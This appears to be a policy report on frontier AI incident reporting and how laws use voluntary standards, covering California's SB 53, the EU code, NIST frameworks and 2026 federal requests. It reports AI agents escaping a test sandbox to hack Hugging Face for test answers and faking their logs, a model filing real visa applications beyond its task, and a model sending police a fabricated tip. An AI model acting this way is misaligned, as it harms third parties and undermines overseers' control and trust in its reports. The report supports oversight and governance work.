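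Very few companies train frontier models, so anonymity will be hard to keep. If Cal OES received a single report in a year, almost any useful description would identify the developer. Until the first annual report appears, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has filed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled SB 53, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with the act, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

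### The Hugging Face breach

In June and July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. The models found a flaw in the one service connecting that environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

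Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without help and announced it on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face shut it down, and then published an account. The company told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. It also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI.

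At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Comparing the facts with each definition shows where it fell short:

| Definition | Facts that fit | Element that failed or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| California: access to weights | Agents broke into another company's systems | No known access to a frontier model's weights; no known injury |
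| California: catastrophic risk | Autonomous cyberattack; agents escaped their developer's control | No mass casualties or billion-dollar damage |
| California: loss of control | Agents left the test environment without permission | No known death or injury |
| California: deception | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | In doubt: the purpose of the test, and whether catastrophic risk materially increased |
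| EU: serious incident | Intrusion into a company's production systems | In doubt: whether the harm was serious enough, or whether the agents exposed personal data |

New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same result as California, but neither law was in force.

The deception category comes closest, but SB 53 excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking skill. It wanted the agents to hack, but not to leave the test environment or tamper with their logs. An Anthropic test from April, in which an early version of the company's Mythos model escaped from an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, would fit the exclusion better.

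Cal OES has a stronger argument on catastrophic risk. The agents were trying to get test answers, which is far less serious than causing 50 deaths. But agents that can break into a company and falsify their own records could do much more harm in a hospital's network, and the act doesn't define how much extra risk is "material". The outside investigators' report came out in late August, after Snow had testified. A cautious developer with the same facts could reasonably have filed a report, though OpenAI is hard to fault for following the state's own reading.

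The notice to EU authorities doesn't prove that EU law required one. The breach fits the AI Act's definition of a serious incident poorly unless the agents exposed personal data or did serious damage. It fits much better in the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. In July, the Commission still had no power to fine a provider for not reporting.

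The public therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that 700 had joined the attack. But they could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behavior in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, which would be the most important questions for a regulator.

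Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. Voluntary disclosure had produced a detailed account of one attack, but OpenAI had not disclosed the German incident in the roughly four months since it happened.

### Visa applications on a live government site

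In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

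The incident fits none of California's categories, because nobody was hurt and the model misled the State Department rather than its developer. It doesn't seem to meet the EU definition either, because there was no serious harm.

A week after the disclosure, three federal agencies published a definition that does seem to fit. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on the task. It can happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use, whether or not it affects anyone outside the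 company. If an attacker manipulated the agent into acting, the event doesn't count.

The Hugging Face breach clearly meets this definition. The visa applications probably do too, although a company might argue that 20 incomplete forms weren't "significant". The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The guidance advises developers to notify the government, but it is voluntary. A few days earlier, the White House had called immediate disclosure "not optional" without specifying any penalty, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

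Another of Anthropic's October disclosures shows the limits of a reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident. In July, one of its models sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even New York's 72-hour limit would have made little difference, and better monitoring would have helped much more.

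### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's definition of a serious incident as narrow. The definition would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

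That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. It would miss the visa applications and the murder tip, because the models used public forms and bypassed no security. It would probably also miss an agent that escaped into OpenAI's own network and went no further. But the word "could" might cover some failed attacks, and the monitoring duty would address the slow discovery in Philadelphia. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, since the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

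GovAI's brief goes further. It makes seven recommendations to US states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
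6. Test safe harbors, which would give developers some legal protection for candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports most of these proposals. Better tracing might have told Hugging Face within hours whose agents it was fighting. Rules on preserving data matter more when agents falsify their own logs. An independent investigator with legal powers could have examined the questions that METR and Redwood agreed to exclude. OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, but GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation either.

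Requiring reports of incidents during tests and internal use would achieve little in California unless the harm requirement also changed. SB 53 and its reporting form already cover internal incidents. The main obstacle is that most of the law's incident categories apply only when someone is hurt.

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That describes the act fairly, and the limit is reasonable, since the state would learn nothing about frontier models from a report of stolen payroll records. But neither OpenAI nor GovAI asked for reports of this kind. The federal guidance distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system, from control incidents, which originate from an AI system. California could require reports of control incidents without requiring reports of payroll theft.

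### Evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

Other industries have dealt with all the main objections to a wider reporting duty, which are that officials would be overwhelmed by minor reports, that secrets would leak, and that companies that report honestly would give their opponents evidence to use in court. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and counts near misses as incidents. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reports.

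American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and a short list of serious incidents. The list includes some near misses, such as when a crew must follow a collision alarm to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. Pilots, controllers and others can report lesser problems voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected more than two million reports since 1976 and receives around 100,000 a year.

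Frontier AI developers would file far fewer reports than NASA receives if the law counted each incident once. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its compute thresholds. If each filed two reports a week, officials would receive 1,560 a year, less than 2% of NASA's volume. This calculation would not hold if the law counted each agent separately, because the Hugging Face attack alone involved 700 agents.

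Cybersecurity reporting shows the risk of defining incidents broadly. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* define incidents to include imminent threats to a computer system and violations of security policy, even if no damage follows. Federal agencies reported about 32,000 incidents under this definition in fiscal year 2023 and classified only 11 as major. CISA can manage this volume because it has a scale for ranking severity. The federal guidance on AI leaves severity scores to future work, so a state that required reports of every AI near miss today would struggle to sort them.

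A reporting rule can cover many organizations and still produce relatively few reports, because the volume depends more on the threshold for a reportable event. A 2022 law calls for companies in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. In its 2024 proposal for implementing the law, CISA estimated that about 316,000 organizations would file about 210,000 reports over the 11 years it analyzed, or fewer than one each.

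These figures support copying aviation's short list rather than requiring reports of all near misses, which GovAI's first recommendation might do. California could make a few events reportable even when they cause no injury, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, or an agent escaping to the internet or tampering with its own logs. It could leave the rest to a voluntary channel until officials have a workable severity scale.

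Aviation also shows that lessons from confidential reports can be shared. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a public, searchable database. Removing these details works less well for AI, because a reader can guess which company had 1,200 agents in a hacking test. An agency could still describe the flaw to other developers privately, and publish the details once those developers had fixed it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's association, also calls for timely notification of the right people.

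Protection for people who report their own mistakes is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days, but not if the violation involved an accident or a crime. A pilot has a personal interest in safe flights, while an AI company may profit from the shortcut that caused an incident, so giving companies the same waiver could excuse too much.

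The 2022 cybersecurity law is a better model. It prevents regulators from basing a penalty solely on a company's report to CISA and keeps the report out of lawsuits. Officials and victims can still sue over the conduct that led to the incident if they can prove their case with other evidence, such as the company's logs.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop the attorney general from using them in court. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed, what engineers knew and when the company found out, which is what a plaintiff needs. Developers have recent reason to worry because California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack became public and sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the state protected only the contents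 of prompt and honest reports, it could still bring a case like this one, and companies would have less reason to write as little as the form allows.

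## How laws give voluntary standards legal effect

The federal guidance on AI incidents is voluntary, and so are most of the documents that supply the technical content of frontier AI laws. Legislators can give these documents legal effect by requiring developers to explain how they use recognized standards, accepting a standard as evidence of compliance, letting outside guidance replace part of a law, or giving companies that follow a standard protection from liability. The benefits to developers vary considerably, but they rarely include filing fewer reports.

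### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known American standard is the NIST AI RMF, which Congress called for in a 2020 law and NIST published in January 2023. NIST intended it for organizations of every size and sector, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software can use it as well as a frontier developer. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, train staff and assign responsibility. The organization keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.
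- Map: describe a system's purpose, users, limits and likely effects, and decide how much risk is tolerable. The organization should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build the system at all.
- Measure: test the system before release and regularly afterwards, including for safety, security, privacy and bias.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, treat them, and prepare to respond to incidents.

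A developer that applied all of this to a new model would produce a long file containing the model's intended uses, a written risk tolerance, estimates of how likely and how serious each harm is, and the test sets, metrics and results. The file would also list the risks that the developer could not or would not measure, and an outside auditor would find that list especially useful.

The framework doesn't require the developer to publish this file or send it to anyone. It also sets no limit on risk, and the developer chooses its own tolerance. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organizations may select only some of the categories. A company that says it follows the NIST AI RMF may therefore have the whole file or just a few policies.

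### Twelve risks of generative AI

Biden's 2023 executive order told NIST to write a companion for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. NIST published this generative AI profile in July 2024, and it remained available after Trump revoked the order. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks and suggests actions for managing them:

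| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, radicalizing material, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing power |
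| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Cheap production of misleading content, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets |
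| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data or software that nobody has vetted properly |

The profile is much broader than the state frontier laws. Only the entries on weapons and information security clearly overlap with SB 53's list of catastrophic risks, while bias, privacy and misinformation fall outside that list.

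But the profile omits the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, so a developer could follow it carefully and still have no plan for an escape. NIST included only risks for which it had evidence in 2024, and set aside "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cited research that found models gave little more help than a search engine. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company.

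NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework's category on workforce diversity and its item on the environmental impact of training are obvious candidates for deletion. If NIST revises the profile in the same way, the entries on information integrity and environmental impacts could be removed too. NIST is also adding material, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

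### California: explaining the use of standards

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its safety framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't list the standards that qualify. Two obvious examples are the NIST AI RMF, which is national, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization.

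Because the act uses the word "approaches", a developer could meet this requirement by writing that it considered the NIST AI RMF and found it unsuitable for frontier models. But the act also requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary standard can become binding once the developer promises to follow it.

How binding a voluntary standard becomes depends on the developer's wording. Suppose a developer's framework includes the sentence "We document the test sets and metrics for every safety evaluation, as the NIST AI RMF recommends." If the developer skips this documentation for one model, it violates the act. If the developer writes only that the NIST AI RMF "informs" its work, a violation is very hard to identify, because NIST lets users choose which parts to apply.

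New York and Illinois include the same subject in their lists. New York requires detail, so citing NIST without further explanation should be riskier there.

### The EU: signing a code to show compliance

The EU's AI Act gives its code of practice a more definite role. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models may "rely on codes of practice" to "demonstrate compliance" with their duties on documentation and copyright. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk may do the same for their heavier duties. Article 56 says officials must "encourage and facilitate" the writing of such codes.

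Thirteen independent experts drafted the current code with input from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that it was adequate. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

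A company that signs the code must also carry out its commitments. Even then, the code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The act gives more weight to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so officials have to show that it has broken the law. Under the act, the code is a stopgap until such standards exist.

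Most of the leading frontier developers signed the code, as did Amazon and IBM. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The code is more specific than the act. For example, it sets fixed deadlines for incident reports, which the act does not. A signatory may therefore accept stricter terms than a court would have imposed.

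As a non-signatory, Meta still has all the legal duties of a provider, but it cannot use the code to show compliance, a method the Commission has accepted in advance. Non-signatories must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that they do this with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about them. The Commission can take commitments made under the code into account when it sets fines.

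The code therefore affects even companies that reject it. If Meta has to explain each difference between its practices and the code, its practices are still judged against the code, though Meta can argue that a different measure works as well.

### Equivalence clauses: federal rules in place of state reports

Under SB 53's equivalence clause for incident reports, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets two conditions, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

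A developer that wants to use the designated document declares this to Cal OES. Under the act, the developer is then "deemed in compliance" with the state's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standards. Failure to meet them "shall constitute a violation of this chapter". California could thus enforce a federal guidance document against a company that chose to use it, even when no federal agency can.

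The clause has no effect until Cal OES designates something. The October 2026 incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA looks like a poor candidate because it covers agents that act without instructions but not the theft of a model's weights.

The clause is also narrow, because it accepts only federal documents and leaves the requirements for a safety framework, a transparency report and internal-use summaries in place. OpenAI had asked for much more. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with all the state's requirements if the developer signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature passed SB 53 the following month without such a provision. When Newsom signed it, he urged legislators to align the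 act with any future national standards that matched or exceeded its protections (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

### Texas and Colorado: standards as a legal defense

Texas uses a voluntary standard to limit liability. Its AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has no reporting scheme for frontier developers. It applies to AI systems of any size and prohibits specific misconduct, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or encourage suicide. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) sets penalties ranging from $10,000 for a violation that a company could have corrected to $200,000 for one it could not, and separate daily penalties for continuing violations.

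A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized risk management framework.

Suppose an employee secretly sets up a hiring tool to reject older applicants. If a rejected applicant complains, or a routine test reveals the pattern, the employer can use the defense without following any standard. If a manager instead finds the problem while reviewing old records, the employer also has to show substantial compliance with the profile or a similar framework.

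Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes the protection more broadly, as covering anyone who substantially complies with NIST's framework or a similar standard. The statute doesn't support this reading well, since it mentions the profile only as a condition on internal review. A company that relied on the broader reading could find that the defense doesn't apply in court. The defense may also matter less than it seems, because a company surprised by a violation can often argue that it lacked the required intent.

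Colorado once planned to give the NIST AI RMF a larger role. Its 2024 AI act required businesses to use "reasonable care" when AI helped make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending. A business could show this care by maintaining a risk program consistent with the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

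Legislators replaced the Colorado AI Act before it took effect. The new law, signed on 14 May 2026, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the duty of reasonable care, the required risk programs and the affirmative defenses. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defenses matters less than it appears, because the new duties are clearer. For example, a business can tell whether it has sent a required notice. A defense based on a standard is most useful when the duty is vague and a business can't be sure that a judge will find its care reasonable.

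The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does accept compliance with some binding rules. A lender that sends a notice required by federal credit law doesn't have to send a second one if the first also contains what Colorado requires.

### One developer under six laws

Suppose a large frontier developer adopts the NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile, signs all three chapters of the EU code, and sells a model with systemic risk in Europe and in all five states.

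| Jurisdiction | What the NIST AI RMF earns | What signing the EU code earns | What remains due |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No formal credit | An accepted way to show compliance | Notice of the model, safety framework, model report, serious incident reports, documentation and training-data summary |
| California | Material for one of the framework's ten subjects | Possibly more material for the same subject | Safety framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries and critical safety incident reports |
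| New York, from 2027 | As in California, but with more detail | As in California | The same four kinds of report, plus a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in New York; framework and yearly audit from 2028 |
| Texas | Part of a defense, if an internal review finds the violation | Possibly the same, if a court accepts the code as a recognized framework | No regular reports; answers to the attorney general after a consumer complaint |
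| Colorado, from 2027 | No defense | No defense | Documentation for business customers, if the developer markets the model for important decisions about people |

In this example, neither step removes any reports. Signing the EU code adds paperwork, because its model report is far more detailed than anything in the text of the act.

The developer saves some work because it can run one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and use the results in both its European model report and its American transparency reports. The file it built with the NIST framework can supply the test records, and auditors in Illinois can examine the same file.

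Reusing commitments is riskier than reusing test results. If the developer published its entire EU safety framework as its California framework, every commitment in it would become enforceable in California, including those on manipulation and other risks that SB 53 doesn't cover. A cautious lawyer might advise writing a shorter document for California.

### The case for relying on standards

So far, standards have not consistently kept up with technology better than statutes. NIST took about nine months to write the generative AI profile, and California's legislature took about as long to pass SB 53. The EU's experts took slightly longer to write the code, and NIST's revision of its main framework was unfinished more than a year after the White House ordered it. Standards bodies can, however, add far more technical detail than a legislature could in the same time.

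The argument from expertise is stronger, because a legislature would struggle to write this technical detail itself. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for using existing national and international standards instead of inventing "arbitrary" ones.

Companies also want to avoid duplicate work. Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason for California to use federal test results, but a weaker one for excusing a company from California's reports. A federal testing agreement might produce nothing that the public could read. If signing the EU code had counted as full compliance, Californians could have lost the public transparency report in exchange for the EU model report, most of which only European officials see.

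### Industry influence, vague duties and changing standards

The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" in SB 53 shows the risk of industry influence, because a weak test may become the consensus if every frontier developer adopts it. Governments can reduce this risk by choosing who writes the standard, as the EU did when it gave the drafting to independent experts. A California bill, SB 813, would create a public commission to write standards for AI auditors, according to the California State Assembly.

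Even public bodies draw on a small pool of specialists. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped write, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how hard it is to keep the experts who write the rules separate from the companies that have to follow them, though they aren't evidence that the report was biased.

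Vagueness is a more immediate problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could say it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group wants federal agencies to set formal standards and hold companies to them. Supporters of SB 53 can reply that such a statement would at least be public, and that the act prohibits misleading claims about these risks. A company that openly did nothing would probably face pressure from customers and legislators, but that is much weaker protection than a legal minimum.

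Formal standards would also have to rest on methods that work. The NIST AI RMF starts from a system's intended purpose, which is fairly easy to describe for a program that reads X-rays but very hard for a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier developers must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature. An agency could reasonably start with narrow requirements, such as keeping test records, and wait for better evidence before setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

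The last objection is that a standard can change without a vote by the legislature that relied on it. Texas is the clearest case, because its defense refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile. If NIST removed the entry on bias, a company could substantially comply with the new profile without testing for bias, and still cite the profile in its defense in a discrimination case. The company would have to find the violation itself to use the defense, which limits the harm.

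Texas could have named the July 2024 version instead. That would have kept unwanted edits from affecting the law, but it would have tied the law to a document that omits loss of control. California's equivalence clause handles the problem better. Cal OES must judge whether a federal document is strict enough before designating it, and must revoke the designation if the document stops meeting the act's conditions. This works only if Cal OES notices the change, so the office needs staff who read each new version.

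## US federal policy since 2025: voluntary agreements and state laws

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a general reporting law for AI developers. A state office that wants to accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own has therefore had few to choose from. The federal government learns about frontier models through voluntary agreements, requests that companies have reason not to refuse, and older laws that happen to cover some AI incidents.

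### What existing law requires

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer, found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior, deceptive conduct or alarming new abilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. What a company must disclose depends on the kind of harm:

| Event | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | A public company must disclose it within four business days of deciding that it is material |
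| Exposure of certain personal data | All 50 states require notice to the people affected, and some also require notice to regulators; federal laws add duties in industries such as health care and finance |
| Misleading claims about a model's safety | No report is due, but the FTC can bring a case |
| Crime by an autonomous AI system | No report is due, but the Justice Department could argue that the developer knowingly or recklessly allowed it |

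The investor rule covers only public companies, and Anthropic did not file for a stock market listing until October 2026. The deadline also starts only when the company itself decides that the incident is material. The company must then disclose the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effect, so investors might learn what it cost without learning why the model behaved as it did.

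None of these rules clearly applied when Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications on a live government site. Nobody lost personal data, and no consumer was harmed. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company in this position may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behavior it found during testing.

### The federal requests of 2026

The Trump administration has tried to fill the gap without new legislation. It has mostly asked rather than ordered:

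| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they asked for | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The president, by executive order | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | No licensing penalty; the framework is voluntary |
| 12 June | Commerce Department | Withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models | Penalties under export control law |
| 29 September | The White House | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |
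| 9 October | The White House AI task force | Immediate disclosure and repair of incidents | No penalty specified |
| 16 October | NIST, the NSA and CISA | Ten practices for handling incidents | None; the practices are voluntary |
| 3 December | The task force, by agreement with six companies | Safety teams, auditors and minimum controls by fixed dates | None; the pledges are voluntary |

### Early access and export controls

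Biden's order called for information from developers about their models. Trump's June order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives officials access to the models themselves. Direct access could be more useful, because officials can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's summary. But the framework's timing is tied to release, so a developer may have used a model internally for months before the 30 days begin.

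The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls, a much stronger power. These controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad and, in some cases, sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company can't easily screen out every foreign user of a public chatbot, so an export restriction can take a model off the market altogether. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored them on 1 July. Refusing to comply would have been risky, since willful violations of export control law can lead to prison sentences of up to 20 years.

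OpenAI later limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats these events together as licensing in practice. No statute requires a company to get permission before selling a frontier model. But a company that has watched Commerce remove a competitor's products has good reason to show officials its next model and accept any delay they suggest.

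In the order, the administration denies creating any licensing requirement, and the text does not create one. The evidence for a licensing system is also fairly thin. It consists of one forced withdrawal lasting 19 days and one limited release, whereas a formal license would apply to every company.

The denial would be more convincing if outsiders could see how the framework works. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A licensing statute would normally set out which tests a model has to pass, how long officials may take and how a company can appeal. Without published rules, companies may face much of the pressure of licensing with none of these protections. The public also doesn't learn what officials found when they tested a model.

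### The September Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less demanding of companies. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026).

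Meta signed the Accord after refusing to sign the far more detailed EU code of practice. Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU code but are not among the six companies in the Accord.

The Accord set no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the White House task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

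- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They respond directly to the year's breakouts. But the companies write their own minimum standards, and the auditors have no binding deadline to finish their work. The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has agreed to announce publicly. A company could meet every deadline without reporting any incidents to the government.

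A signatory that ignored the Accord would face no penalty under it, but it might face an FTC case if it kept telling customers that an outside auditor was checking its models. The December deadlines did not make the Accord binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

### The October demand for incident reports

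The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, demanded incident reports the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. It called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force also required companies to repair any harm. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," it warned, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

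At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing the process for sending reports, Hoefer writes. It also adopted a charter that gives it 120 days for its work, or until mid-February 2027 if the count began at that meeting. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

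One advantage of giving the job to the Pentagon is that its staff can handle classified information and assess a serious cyberattack. But the department is also a customer of AI companies, and in February it had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply models on its terms. A company in such a dispute might hesitate to send the department a candid account of its failures.

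### The ten voluntary practices

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day is much more specific. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and it divides the work into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
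| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

Under the first practice, a developer gives an agent only the access its task requires and uses infrastructure that the developer discards afterwards. Where possible, the agent can reach only approved network addresses, through a gateway the developer monitors. The developer also restricts channels that agents could use to coordinate without permission or to copy a model's weights. It should expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigured systems, and needs a way to stop them quickly.

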